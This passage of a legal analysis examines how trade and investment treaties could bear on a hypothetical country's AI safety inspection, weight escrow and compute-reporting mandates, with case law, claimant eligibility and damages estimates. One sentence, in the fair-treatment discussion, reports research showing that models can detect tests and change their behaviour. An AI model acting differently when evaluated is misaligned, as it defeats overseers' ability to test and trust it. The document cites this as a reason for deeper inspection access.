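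The clauses also concern cryptography that a product uses. A messaging device needs its private key to protect customers' conversations, and a government that obtains the key can read them. The key to F's deposit protects only a stored file. F would create that key to comply with Country A's law, and handing over part of it would not expose any customer. The risk to escrow is remote, although it would rise if F sold robots containing encrypted weights and Country A demanded the key that unlocks every robot.

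### Is compute reporting the safest mandate?

Of the three mandates in Country A's law, quarterly compute reporting is the least exposed, and it avoids most of these rules. It does not limit how many models a company may sell, or require the company to store data locally or reveal a key. The TBT agreement also fits poorly, because the duty falls on the developer and sets no requirement for a product.

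The reporting threshold can still be discriminatory, since a complainant at the WTO doesn't have to prove that a measure has reduced trade. But a report costs almost nothing for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so a complainant would find it hard to show that the requirement changes the conditions of competition. Even if F's home state won, lawful retaliation could not exceed the value of the lost trade, which would be close to zero. The threshold is much riskier for Country A when it also determines who must delay a release for 30 days.

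Country A would take on more risk if it tried to verify the reports through hardware. It could, for example, require AI chips to sign a record of their own activity with a secret key, so that a developer could not easily falsify the record. Chips are commercially sold goods that use cryptography. A law that made a foreign chipmaker disclose those signing keys before selling in Country A would come much closer than weight escrow does to what the cryptography clauses forbid. The complaint would then come from the chipmaker's home state, which may not be F's.

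## Which AI developers and shareholders could bring an investment claim?

Only governments can bring trade complaints, but a developer or shareholder can bring an investment claim itself if it meets certain conditions. An applicable treaty must be in force, the state must have agreed to arbitrate, and the claimant must be a protected investor with an investment in the state's territory. Many of the most likely claimants would not meet these conditions. For example, an American developer cannot take the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada or Japan to investment arbitration unless it owns its business there through a company in another country.

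### Treaties with and without arbitration

Both the investor's home state and the host state, where the investment is, must be parties to the treaty. The United States and China have no investment treaty. *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors* (Saliba, 2024) suggests this may be why TikTok fought American restrictions in domestic courts.

A host state consents to arbitration by making a standing offer in the treaty to any qualifying investor, who accepts it by filing a claim. Some treaties protect investors without making this offer. For example, the trade agreement between the United States and Australia, in force since 2005, has a full investment chapter that only the two governments can enforce.

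Some of China's older treaties, including those with the United Kingdom and Japan, let investors arbitrate only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation, as Saliba points out. Tribunals disagree about whether such wording also lets them decide if an expropriation occurred. In 2009 a tribunal let a Hong Kong investor argue that Peru had expropriated his company, although the treaty mentioned only the amount of compensation. In 2017 a tribunal hearing a claim against Mongolia held that the state must first have formally declared an expropriation. Even under the broader reading, an investor cannot bring a claim for unfair treatment that falls short of expropriation, which is the complaint an inspected developer is most likely to have.

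### Shareholders can sue too

Most treaties give a company the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, and most treat shares as an investment. One inspection could therefore lead to several claims, from the developer's parent company and from its shareholders, possibly under different treaties.

Shareholders can bring a claim without controlling the company. The American hedge fund Elliott Associates owned about 7% of a Samsung company at the time of a disputed merger in 2015. It later brought a claim over the merger under the US-Korea trade agreement and won damages in 2023. An English court ruled in 2026 that the tribunal had jurisdiction over the acts of South Korea's presidential office but not those of the national pension service, and the arbitration has continued.

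The US government has long argued that treaties worded like this one do not let shareholders recover a fall in share value that merely reflects harm to the company. In *Kappes v. Guatemala* (2020), a majority of the tribunal rejected that view under a treaty with nearly the same wording, but the question is still open. It matters for frontier AI because large outside investors hold minority stakes in several leading developers. A developer that wanted good relations with a regulator might be unable to stop these investors from suing.

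### When is an AI company only a trader?

Investment treaties don't protect traders, meaning companies that make a product at home and sell it abroad. In *Bayview v. Mexico* (2007), Texan farmers and irrigation districts complained that Mexico was withholding river water they relied on. The tribunal held that their investments were entirely in the United States, so the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) did not protect them against Mexico.

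The facts of *Apotex v. United States* (2013) are closer to an AI developer's situation. Apotex made generic drugs in Canada, prepared the documents that American regulators required and sold the drugs in the United States. The tribunal called this cross-border trade. A developer that trains a model in its home country, writes its safety documentation there and sells access over the internet is doing much the same thing.

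Other tribunals have accepted fairly thin connections to the host state. SGS, a Swiss company, inspected goods abroad before they were shipped to the Philippines. In 2004, a tribunal held that SGS's liaison office in the Philippines, which employed several people and coordinated much of the work, was enough of a connection. In *LESI v. Algeria* (2006), the tribunal held that an investor may spend part of its money at home if the spending serves a project in the host state.

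Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, conclude that a local subsidiary, servers, customers, revenue, registered intellectual property or contracts may each connect a technology company to a country. They think any substantial business operations or economic impact there would probably be enough, but warn that a firm operating purely over the internet may count as a trader. Two of the three are lawyers at Cooley, a firm that advises technology companies. They seem too generous in counting customers and revenue, since every exporter, including Apotex, has both abroad.

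A subsidiary is a much stronger basis for a claim, because its shares are themselves an asset in the host state, and a data centre is stronger still. Contracts are less certain to qualify. A five-year agreement to run a model for a local bank involves commitment and risk, while thousands of monthly subscriptions look like ordinary sales. Duration and risk matter because tribunals under the World Bank's convention usually apply the *Salini* test, named after a 2001 case against Morocco. The test requires the investor to have contributed money or other assets, taken a risk, stayed for some time and contributed to the host state's economy. Tribunals outside the convention often drop the last requirement.

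Companies may also undermine their own claims. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, it said the company had denied operating in Italy. A company that takes that position to avoid a regulator will struggle to convince a tribunal later that it had an investment in the country.

Developer F sells through a subsidiary in Country A, so it passes the territory test for that business. Its weights are a harder case because the parent company owns them and keeps them in its home country. The subsidiary's lost sales are clearly losses to an investment in Country A, but a fall in the worldwide value of the weights, which F most wants to protect, is not clearly such a loss. Escrow would put a copy of the weights in Country A, but a tribunal might not regard the copy as an investment, because F would have placed it there under compulsion and would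 not expect to earn anything from it.

A state that wants to avoid claims should therefore be cautious about requiring developers to set up a local company, because that company could give a developer the investment it lacked. Some countries have required this of technology firms to make them easier to regulate. The EU's AI Act requires only that a foreign developer appoint an authorised representative in the EU, which can be an unrelated firm.

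### Who is covered against whom

The table covers claims that an investor could bring directly, without moving ownership to another country. It assumes that the investor passes the territory test.

| Investor | State | Can the investor arbitrate? |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | EU | No, there is no investment treaty |
| American developer | Nine central and eastern EU members | Yes, mostly under treaties from the 1990s |
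| American developer | Other EU members, including France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands | No |
| American developer | United Kingdom, Japan | No |
| American developer | Canada | No, NAFTA's arbitration has ended |
| American developer | South Korea, Singapore | Yes, under trade agreements |
| Chinese developer | All EU members except Ireland | Yes, but the older treaties may cover only compensation for expropriation |
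| Chinese developer | United Kingdom | Only over compensation for expropriation |
| Chinese developer | Canada | Yes, except over some foreign investment decisions |
| Singaporean or South Korean shareholder in an American developer | United States | Yes |
| Emirati, Qatari, Saudi or Japanese shareholder in an American developer | United States | No |

The nine EU members that have investment treaties with the United States are Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. Few frontier developers have much business in these countries. Another obstacle is that the Commission does the inspecting under the AI Act, so a claim against Poland, for example, would have to hold Poland responsible for the Commission's inspection. In *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012), the tribunal held that a state is not responsible merely for obeying a binding Commission decision.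 That ruling would help Poland less than it helped Hungary, because the EU was a party to the treaty in that case and is not a party to the American ones. But a claim against a member state over an inspection that it neither ordered nor carried out would still be weak.

NAFTA let American investors sue Canada, but the USMCA, which replaced it in July 2020, kept investor arbitration only between the United States and Mexico. Most American investors in Mexico, including AI developers, can bring claims for discrimination and direct expropriation but not for unfair treatment, and they must usually spend up to 30 months in Mexican courts first. A transitional rule allowed claims over older investments in all three countries until mid-2023. In 2024, the tribunal hearing a Canadian pipeline company's claim against the United States held that this rule covered only breaches that occurred while NAFTA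 was in force. An American developer therefore cannot bring an investment claim against a future Canadian inspection law, nor can a Canadian shareholder bring one against an American law.

Chinese developers have much wider treaty protection in Europe. China's treaties with the Netherlands (2001), Germany (2003) and France (2007) let investors take investment disputes generally to arbitration. The investment agreement that the EU and China announced in 2020 would not have given investors a right to arbitrate, and the EU never ratified it. Canada's treaty with China took effect in October 2014 and lasts at least 15 years. It excludes some decisions Canada makes after reviewing a foreign investment, but an inspection law for all developers would not be one of them.

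Foreign investors in American developers clearly have an investment in the United States, so whether they can bring a claim depends on the treaty. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority both invested in Anthropic in 2025, and Abu Dhabi's MGX and Japan's SoftBank have invested in OpenAI. Of the four, only GIC comes from a country whose investors can take the United States to arbitration. The US-Singapore trade agreement allows this and covers state-owned companies. The United States might object that a sovereign fund is part of its government, because the World Bank's convention is for disputes between a country and another country's nationals. Tribunals have generally asked whether the state-owned investor was acting commercially, and GIC could avoid the objection by choosing different arbitration rules. If GIC had a claim over a Californian law, the federal government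 would have to answer it, because under international law a country is responsible for what its states do.

### Moving ownership to a country with a treaty

A company that no treaty protects can sometimes gain protection by restructuring. An American developer could hold its Canadian subsidiary through a company in Singapore or Japan, because investors from those countries can bring arbitration claims against Canada under the CPTPP. Such restructuring is generally lawful if the company does it early enough. In *Tidewater v. Venezuela* (2013), a shipping group had moved its Venezuelan business under a Barbados company. The tribunal accepted its claim because the group could not reasonably have foreseen the nationalisation that followed.

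Philip Morris restructured too late to use an investment treaty against Australia's plain packaging requirement for cigarettes. Australia announced the requirement in April 2010. In February 2011, Philip Morris Asia, a Hong Kong company, bought the group's Australian business, which a Swiss company had owned until then. Hong Kong had an investment treaty with Australia, but Switzerland did not. Philip Morris Asia notified Australia of its claim four months later. In December 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the case because the group had reorganised mainly to gain treaty protection against a dispute it could already foresee, which made the claim an abuse of rights. The tribunal never decided whether plain packaging breached the treaty, but the case still affected other governments that were considering similar laws.

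The ruling leaves AI developers unsure how long they have to reorganise. General talk about regulating AI probably doesn't make a particular dispute foreseeable, since otherwise no technology company could ever reorganise. A firm government announcement probably does, even before a bill exists, because Australia had announced its policy but not yet passed the law when Philip Morris reorganised. The September 2026 call for mandatory testing falls between the two because it is not binding and gives few details. A developer that reorganised now would therefore have a reasonable case against a country that had only signed the call. Its case would be much weaker against Australia, which is already considering an AI control bill, and weaker still if the claim concerned the AI Act's inspection powers, which are in force.

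In *Zeph Investments v. Australia*, by contrast, the money came from Australia. In 2019 Clive Palmer, an Australian mining magnate, made a Singaporean company called Zeph the parent of his Australian business. The next year Western Australia passed a law to block his companies' claims for damages over an iron ore project. Zeph sought about A$300 billion under a trade agreement between Australia, New Zealand and the countries of Southeast Asia. In September 2025 the tribunal ruled that it had no jurisdiction. The ruling is discouraging for any developer that hopes to sue its own government through a foreign holding company.

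Many newer treaties also let a state deny their benefits to shell companies. Under the CPTPP, Canada could refuse to arbitrate with an American-owned Singaporean company if the company has no substantial business activities in any member country except Canada. Registration alone in Singapore would not be enough, but a large regional office might be, and many American technology companies already have one there. Many of them have their European headquarters in Ireland, but that would not help them bring a claim because Ireland has no bilateral investment treaties in force.

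### Four technology disputes, all at the notice stage

Technology companies have made little use of investment treaties so far. Lightfoot and colleagues list fourteen disputes since 2003, most of them about contracts, concessions and licences rather than new regulation. Discussions of AI often mention one of these, Uber's dispute with Colombia, along with three newer disputes. None of the four is known to have gone beyond a notice to the state that the investor intends to sue.

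The most important dispute for inspection mandates concerns Coupang, an American-listed company that runs South Korea's largest online shop. After a former employee gained access to about 33 million customer accounts in 2025, many government agencies began investigating the company. Two American investment firms, which say they own Coupang shares worth more than $1.5 billion, responded on 22 January with Greenoaks and Altimeter's *Notice of Intent to Bring Arbitration Claims Against the Republic of Korea* (2026). They allege that the government used the breach as a pretext to help Korean and Chinese competitors, and that about 400 investigators made more than 1,100 requests for documents and other information. They complain about inspections and threatened fines as well as the treatment of Coupang's rivals, so they are challenging how South Korea enforces its rules.

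Under the US-Korea agreement, an investor must give notice at least 90 days before filing a claim, so this was not yet a lawsuit, although Axios' *U.S. investors sue South Korea over Coupang "discrimination"* (2026) described it as one. Three more shareholders gave notice in February, according to Financial News (2026), and South Korea hired lawyers in March. No formal claim appears to have followed. The agreement gives the investors three years to file from when they learned of the treaty breach and their loss.

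Meanwhile, South Korea has continued to enforce its laws. Its privacy regulator fined Coupang about 423 billion won ($315 million) in June. In September, the Seoul High Court refused to suspend the competition authority's on-site inspection, which Coupang had resisted because it received no advance notice (Lee, 2026, *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks*). In November, another court rejected Coupang's challenge to the fine (The Korea Times, 2026, *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine*).

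The shareholders also asked the US Trade Representative to investigate under Section 301, the law that allows unilateral tariffs. They withdrew that petition on 9 March but said their treaty claim was unaffected (Greenoaks and Altimeter, 2026). A White House official still criticised the fine in late November, saying it broke a promise between the two countries (서, 2026, *韓 쿠팡 과징금, 국가 간 약속 어긴 행위*). A regulator that inspects an American AI developer could likewise face a treaty claim from the developer's shareholders and pressure from the American government at the same time.

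The Dutch and Canadian disputes concern security measures against single companies, not general regulation. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Wingtech has given notice under the China-Netherlands treaty, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. Lightfoot and colleagues put the threatened claim at $8 billion. In June 2025 Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to close its Canadian business because of espionage concerns. Hikvision challenged the order in a Canadian court and threatened a claim under the Canada-China treaty. Canada will probably argue that the treaty excludes the order from arbitration because it followed a national security review of a foreign investment. Both disputes were still at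 this stage in spring 2026.

Uber's dispute with Colombia is the oldest and came closest to a challenge to regulation. A Colombian authority ordered Uber to stop its ride-hailing service in December 2019, and the company gave notice under the US-Colombia trade agreement. A Colombian court revoked the order a few months later. No tribunal has heard the dispute, although lawyers sometimes call it "Uber v. Colombia". Lightfoot and colleagues found no registered claim, but Saliba notes that Uber has not withdrawn its notice.

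## Would an investment claim against an inspection mandate succeed?

Suppose Developer F qualifies for treaty protection and takes Country A to arbitration. Its claim would probably fail if Country A applied its law fairly and kept F's secrets, because tribunals have usually upheld general health and environmental rules. F would have a much better case if officials broke a specific promise, favoured a local rival or leaked its weights. An escrow requirement could also be challenged under the few treaties that forbid states to demand technology.

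### Fair and equitable treatment

Nearly every investment treaty requires fair and equitable treatment of investors, and investors rely on this requirement more than any other. According to UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025), a survey by the UN's trade and development body, investors alleged a breach of this requirement in about 85% of cases. Tribunals found such a breach in about 70% of the cases that investors won.

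A state can breach its promise of fair and equitable treatment by acting arbitrarily, denying the investor a fair procedure, or defeating expectations that it created and the investor relied on. Many older treaties contain the promise without defining it. The CPTPP and the USMCA limit it to the minimum standard that customary international law requires, so an investor usually has to prove more serious misconduct. Under both, a state does not breach the promise merely by acting against an investor's expectations, even if the investor loses money.

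F might argue that it entered Country A when no inspection law existed and expected this to continue. Philip Morris used a similar argument against Uruguay, which in 2008 limited each cigarette brand to a single variant and in 2009 required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of each pack. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tribunal rejected the argument, holding that a company selling a harmful product cannot expect the rules to stay the same unless the government has promised that they will. It also gave the health authorities wide discretion and let Uruguay, a small country, rely on research from elsewhere. Philip Morris had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

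One of the three arbitrators dissented on the single-variant rule, which he thought arbitrary, partly because Uruguay had adopted it with almost no study of whether it would work. Country A's escrow requirement has a similar weakness, since little evidence shows that it would make anyone safer. The case for white-box access is better documented, because researchers have shown that models can detect tests and change their behaviour.

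*Eli Lilly v. Canada* (2017) concerned a change in the law. Canadian courts had cancelled the company's patents on two drugs, Strattera and Zyprexa, because when it applied for them, it had not shown that the drugs would do what the patents promised. Eli Lilly called this a dramatic new rule and sought C$500 million. The tribunal found that the rule had developed gradually and had a rational purpose, so it rejected the claim. Country A's law would be more abrupt, but a legislature is expected to make new rules. F would still have to show that this one was arbitrary or unfair.

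F could also complain about how inspectors treated it. In *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), an American company challenged Canada's decision to cancel its registrations for pesticides containing lindane, a toxic chemical used to treat canola seed. A Canadian review board had criticised parts of the regulator's procedure, and the regulator had then reassessed the chemical. The tribunal looked at the process as a whole, found no bad faith and declined to second-guess a specialised agency's science. An occasional mistake by Country A's inspectors would therefore not be enough for F to win, especially if F could ask for a second review.

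Investors have done much better when a state withdrew benefits that it had used to attract them. Spain offered generous guaranteed prices for renewable electricity and later cut them. By the end of 2024, investors had won 31 of the 43 concluded renewable energy cases against Spain, according to UNCTAD. Country A would take a similar risk if it persuaded F to build a data centre by promising in writing not to demand F's weights for ten years, and then passed the escrow law. A minister's speech about welcoming innovation would be much weaker evidence of a promise.

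### Indirect expropriation and police powers

A state expropriates an investment directly by seizing it or taking legal title, and indirectly through a measure that has an equivalent effect but leaves the investor as the owner. Under the CPTPP's investment chapter, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, a tribunal assessing indirect expropriation considers the measure's economic impact, its interference with reasonable expectations behind the investment, and its character. A fall in value is not enough by itself. Tribunals generally look for the loss of nearly all of an investment's value, or of control over it.

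A short delay is far from an expropriation. In *S.D. Myers v. Canada* (2000), a Canadian export ban kept an American waste company from bringing toxic waste across the border for about 16 months. The tribunal held that the ban had only postponed a business opportunity, so it was not an expropriation. The expropriation claims by Chemtura and Philip Morris also failed, because lindane products made up a fairly small part of Chemtura's Canadian sales and Philip Morris's business in Uruguay remained profitable. F could likewise keep selling its older models while inspectors examined the new one.

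Even a measure that causes severe losses may not be an expropriation. Under the *police powers* doctrine, a state does not owe compensation for good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation that serves a public purpose and follows due process. *Methanex v. United States* (2005) is the best-known example. California had banned a petrol additive called MTBE after it polluted drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made one of the additive's ingredients, claimed about $970 million. The tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction, but added that the claim would have failed anyway because the ban had a public purpose, rested on a serious scientific study and applied to everyone. The tribunal recognised an exception where the government had specifically promised the investor that it would not regulate.

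The CPTPP and the USMCA include a version of this doctrine, under which non-discriminatory rules designed and applied to protect aims such as health and safety are not indirect expropriations "except in rare circumstances". More than two-thirds of the investment agreements signed between 2021 and 2025 contain detailed limits of this kind, according to UNCTAD (2026), but investors brought the vast majority of their 2025 cases under treaties from before 2010. A state can still rely on the doctrine when a treaty lacks such a clause. The tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* applied it as part of customary law, under a 1988 treaty that did not mention it.

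The police powers doctrine protects regulation better than it protects taking property. Costa Rica took an American-owned estate in 1978 to enlarge a national park, and in 2000 a tribunal held that the environmental purpose did not reduce the compensation Costa Rica owed. Escrow falls between regulation and taking. If Country A only stores a sealed copy of the weights, F still has the original and can sell access to it as before, so there is probably no expropriation. If Country A uses the copy to run its own chatbot, or gives it to a local company, it is taking the benefit of F's property, and the police powers defence becomes much weaker.

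Breaking a promise of secrecy could also amount to a taking. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected to the US government's power to disclose data the company had submitted to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that the company's trade secrets were property. It ruled that the government could owe compensation for disclosing data it had received under an explicit guarantee of confidentiality, but not for disclosing data submitted later under a law that allowed disclosure. The ruling does not bind investment tribunals, but the CPTPP's three factors closely resemble the test the court applied.

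A pending case may test a similar argument under an investment treaty. Lightfoot and colleagues report that in *Einarsson v. Canada*, the shareholders of a company that surveyed the seabed for oil and gas claim that Canada disclosed the company's seismic data without paying for it. A ruling for the investors would be more relevant to escrow than the pesticide and tobacco cases, because the dispute concerns valuable information that a government released.

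If thieves stole the weights from Country A's custodian, F could also invoke the treaty's promise of *full protection and security*, which traditionally requires a state to take reasonable care to protect an investment from physical harm. Lightfoot and colleagues think it could extend to cyberattacks. That is plausible under an older, broadly worded treaty, particularly if the state had forced F to place the weights with the custodian. The CPTPP requires only the level of police protection that customary law demands, so a claim about poor computer security would be harder to win.

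### Discrimination

Country A must not treat F or its subsidiary less favourably than domestic investors "in like circumstances". The outcome often depends on which domestic company the tribunal compares the investor with. Methanex wanted to be compared with American producers of ethanol, which could replace MTBE in petrol. The tribunal instead compared it with American producers of methanol, the chemical Methanex made, whom the ban had hurt in the same way.

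S.D. Myers won its discrimination claim but lost its expropriation claim. Canada said its ban on waste exports protected the environment, but the tribunal found that it mainly protected Canadian waste companies from American competition. Canada's environment minister had told parliament that Canadians should handle the waste in Canada. The tribunal later awarded the company about C$6 million.

A compute threshold that narrowly spares the leading local developer would therefore help F here, as it would in a trade case, especially if ministers had said they wanted to help that developer. Country A would answer that a developer below the threshold is not in like circumstances, because its models pose less danger. The USMCA supports this answer, because in the text published by Global Affairs Canada, whether circumstances are alike depends partly on whether the state distinguishes between investors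 for legitimate public welfare reasons. A CPTPP footnote has the same effect.

Most treaties also forbid a state from treating one foreign investor worse than another. This rule could prohibit a sensible way of reducing duplicate inspections. If Country A accepted safety reports from its allies' inspectors and exempted their developers from its own inspection, F might have to wait 30 days while a competitor from an allied country released its model immediately. Country A could avoid most of this risk by publishing its requirements for foreign inspections and accepting any inspection that met them.

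Compute reporting requirements have extra protection. Under the CPTPP and the USMCA, the rules against discrimination do not prevent a state from requiring a foreign investor to provide information about its investment "solely for informational or statistical purposes", provided the state protects confidential details. Country A could therefore require only foreign developers to report compute figures, but it would lose this protection if it also used the figures to decide who needed an inspection. The treaties separately preserve its power to obtain information by applying its laws fairly and in good faith.

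### Is an inspection a forced transfer of technology?

Some treaties ban *performance requirements*, conditions that a state places on an investor, such as buying local goods. Tribunals enforce these bans. In *Mobil and Murphy v. Canada* (2012), two American oil companies challenged guidelines that made them spend a share of their revenue on research and training in Newfoundland and Labrador. The tribunal ruled for the companies because the guidelines in practice forced them to buy local services.

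Article 9.10 of the CPTPP bars a state from making an investor transfer technology, production methods or "other proprietary knowledge" to "a person in its territory". Article 14.10 of the USMCA is almost identical. Lightfoot and colleagues argue that a state might breach such a ban if it made a foreign AI company give local authorities access to its algorithms or models before approving them. "Proprietary knowledge" easily covers model weights, as does the same phrase in Malaysia's agreement with the United States. But the ban applies only if there is a transfer and the recipient is "a person".

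The CPTPP's wording suggests that access alone is not a transfer. Its source code clause bans compulsory access as well as compulsory transfer, while Article 9.10 mentions only transfer. If showing something to an inspector were a transfer, the source code clause would not need to mention access. In ordinary usage, too, transferring technology means enabling someone else to use it. An inspector who runs tests on F's computers and leaves with a report cannot then run F's model independently.

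F replies that knowledge, unlike a machine, can pass to someone who merely sees it. Article 9.10 gives this some support. It lets a state require companies to train local workers, but only if the training does not require a transfer of proprietary knowledge. The negotiators evidently thought that people could receive technology by learning it. The argument is weak when an inspector looks at test results and activations, but stronger when an inspector spends weeks reading the training code, especially if that inspector may later work for a competitor.

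The recipient must also be a person in Country A's territory. The CPTPP defines a person as an individual or an enterprise, and Article 9.10 elsewhere distinguishes "the Party" from "a person of the Party". This suggests that a government ministry is not a person, although a state-owned company is. Lightfoot and colleagues say the ban covers transfers to "an enterprise or authority", but the word "authority" does not appear in the ban's text. F could argue that each inspector is an individual and therefore a person, but a tribunal would probably treat the inspectors as the government unless they could keep or use what they learned for themselves.

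| What Country A requires | Is it a transfer? | Is the recipient "a person"? |
|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors test the model on F's premises | Probably not | Probably not |
| A private auditor reads the training code | Possibly | Yes |
| A government vault holds the weights, and F keeps the key | Doubtful | Probably not |
| A private custodian holds the weights, and F keeps the key | Doubtful | Yes |
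| A private custodian holds the weights and the key | Probably | Yes |
| A local company receives the weights to use | Yes | Yes |

Escrow is closer to a transfer than inspection is, because a complete copy changes hands. Encryption matters more here than under the source code clauses, because a custodian without the key has a file but no usable technology or knowledge. If Country A splits the key so that the regulator and a court can open the file together, F can argue that it has already given up control. Country A can answer that nobody receives the technology until they open the file.

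Both articles contain exceptions that could exempt the law. One covers measures that require disclosure of proprietary information and are within the scope of, and consistent with, Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO rule on trade secrets. A narrow reading would limit this exception to test data for drugs and farm chemicals, the only information that Article 39 expressly mentions governments requiring. The broader reading fits the text better, because the exception refers to the whole of Article 39, which protects trade secrets of every kind. On that reading, a confidential inspection is exempt even if it counts as a transfer. Escrow is less certain to be exempt, because the exception refers to disclosure, not to handing over a copy.

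The other useful exception covers measures necessary to protect human life or health, or to secure compliance with laws consistent with the agreement. Country A could ban the release of models that give substantial help with biological weapons, then defend inspections as necessary to enforce the ban. The measure must not be arbitrary or a disguised restriction on trade or investment. Escrow would again be harder to defend, because a sealed copy on F's own premises might serve the same purpose.

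These exceptions are newer than the ban. NAFTA's version of the ban, in the text published by the Organization of American States, allowed technology transfers that a court or competition authority ordered to remedy a breach of competition law. It also allowed rules requiring companies to use a technology to meet general health, safety or environmental standards. It had no exception for disclosing trade secrets to a regulator.

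Few developers could bring this claim. Lightfoot and colleagues note that most investment treaties do not ban performance requirements. The CPTPP does, in Article 9.10, and lets investors take claims under the ban to arbitration. The USMCA's ordinary route to arbitration excludes such claims, except for certain companies that hold government contracts. Article 9.10 also protects investments owned by companies from outside the CPTPP, so Canada could breach it by demanding technology from an American developer's Canadian subsidiary. The developer could not arbitrate as an American investor, but another member government, such as Japan, could bring a complaint.

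### How tribunals calculate damages

Under the CPTPP, a tribunal can award money or the return of property, and the state may pay instead of returning the property. The tribunal cannot suspend the disputed law while it hears the case or award punitive damages. For an expropriation, the investor receives the investment's fair market value immediately before the taking. For other breaches, tribunals generally try to put the investor in the financial position it would have been in without the breach.

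Tribunals often value a business using *discounted cash flow*. They estimate its future profits, then reduce each year's figure because money received later is worth less and may never arrive. In *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan* (2019), a company had spent more than $220 million exploring and planning a copper and gold mine before the authorities refused it a mining lease. The tribunal estimated profits over a mine life of 56 years. Mehranvar (2026), in *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms*, puts the award at about $6 billion, including $4 billion in lost profits, although the mine never operated. Most of the rest was interest. Mehranvar, who wants states to abolish this kind of arbitration, calls the profits speculative. The tribunal considered them predictable enough because the company had a detailed feasibility study and copper and gold have established markets.

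An AI model's profits are harder to forecast decades ahead, since a better model may replace it within months. The USMCA also forbids awards for losses that are "inherently speculative", and F would have to prove that the breach caused its loss. In *Bilcon v. Canada*, an American family wanted to open a quarry, and a tribunal found in 2015 that an environmental panel had rejected the proposal unfairly. The family claimed more than $440 million but received $7 million, because it could not prove that a fair review would have approved the quarry. If Country A's inspectors unfairly refused to clear F's model, F would have to show that a fair inspection would have cleared it.

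### How often investors win

States have won more investment cases than they have lost. According to UNCTAD, 1,050 investment treaty cases had ended by the end of 2024. States won 38% and investors won compensation in 29%. The parties settled 17%, and 14% stopped for other reasons. In 2%, the tribunal found a breach but awarded nothing. Investors filed another 56 known cases in 2025, bringing the total filed to 1,463.

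The median award between 2015 and 2024 was $40 million, but a few very large awards raised the average to about $234 million. In September 2025, UNCTAD calculated that successful investors received about 25% of what they had claimed. UNCTAD's later report, *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025), gives 35%, based on its 2024 research. In cases at the World Bank's arbitration centre, about a fifth of successful investors received more than three-quarters of their claim and another fifth received less than a tenth, according to Enyo Law's *What ICSID 2025 statistics mean for investors and states*.

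The 29% win rate probably overstates F's chances, because many of these cases concern cancelled contracts, refused permits or withdrawn subsidies, not safety rules that apply to a whole industry. Lightfoot and colleagues think claims against rules based on genuine safety concerns about new technology would be unlikely to succeed. McLaughlin (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, is less confident, arguing that investment law is an unpredictable setting for disputes about AI, where people still disagree about what the rules should be. His doubts are partly justified, because the dangers of tobacco and lindane were much better established than those of frontier AI. But the tribunals in those cases mostly asked whether the government had acted reasonably and in good faith, which Country A can show without proving that a disaster would otherwise occur.

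### What a three-month delay might cost

Suppose Country A's inspectors take three months instead of 30 days, and a tribunal rules that the whole delay was unlawful. The figures below are invented and ignore tax. They count only the subsidiary's losses in Country A, because the CPTPP limits compensation to losses that F suffers as an investor.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing sales | The subsidiary earns $400 million a year | $33.3 million a month |
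| Extra sales from the new model | It would raise revenue by 30% from the first day | $10 million a month |
| Lost revenue | The delay lasts three months, and no sales are recovered later | $30 million |
| Lost profit | F saves half of that revenue in running costs | $15 million |
| Interest | 5% a year, without compounding, for four years | $3 million |
| Total | No customers leave permanently | $18 million |

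If the tribunal accepted the 30-day inspection and objected only to the other two months, the total would fall to $12 million. F's lawyers would instead argue that the delay had driven customers away permanently. If F lost a tenth of its existing business for five years, with the same profit margin and a discount rate of 10% a year, it could claim about $76 million more. This loss would be hard to prove if F's main competitors also had to wait for inspections.

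Defending the case might cost Country A more than its expected liability for the delay. States spend an average of about $5.7 million per case, according to UNCTAD. Even if F had a 29% chance of winning the full $18 million, Country A's expected liability would be only about $5.2 million.

A leak from escrow could cost far more. On the same assumptions, the subsidiary makes $200 million a year in profit. If the leak destroyed all that profit for five years, F could claim about $760 million before interest. Country A would reply that the stolen model would have been obsolete within a year or two, which would reduce the claim to about $180–350 million.

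## Do the security and public-interest exceptions cover AI safety inspection?

Treaty exceptions let a state do things that the treaty otherwise forbids. Country A needs one only if its inspection regime is found to breach a treaty rule, most likely because of its escrow requirement or its inspectors' access to inference code. *Security exceptions* cover a state's most serious interests and give it the most freedom. *General exceptions* cover wider aims such as public order and health, but a state must pass stricter tests to use them.

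### The WTO's closed list

The WTO agreements on goods, services and intellectual property contain nearly identical security exceptions (reproduced in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). Each lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Separate paragraphs let a member withhold information for security reasons and carry out its duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace.

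A WTO panel first interpreted these words in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. According to the panel report (WTO, 2019), Russia did not specifically address Ukraine's evidence. It mainly argued that each member decides for itself when its security is at stake, and that the panel therefore had no power to review the restrictions.

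The panel disagreed, because the three situations are meant to limit the exception and could not do so if each member alone decided whether they existed. The panel therefore decided for itself whether there was an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It found that the conflict with Ukraine qualified, though an ordinary political or economic dispute would not.

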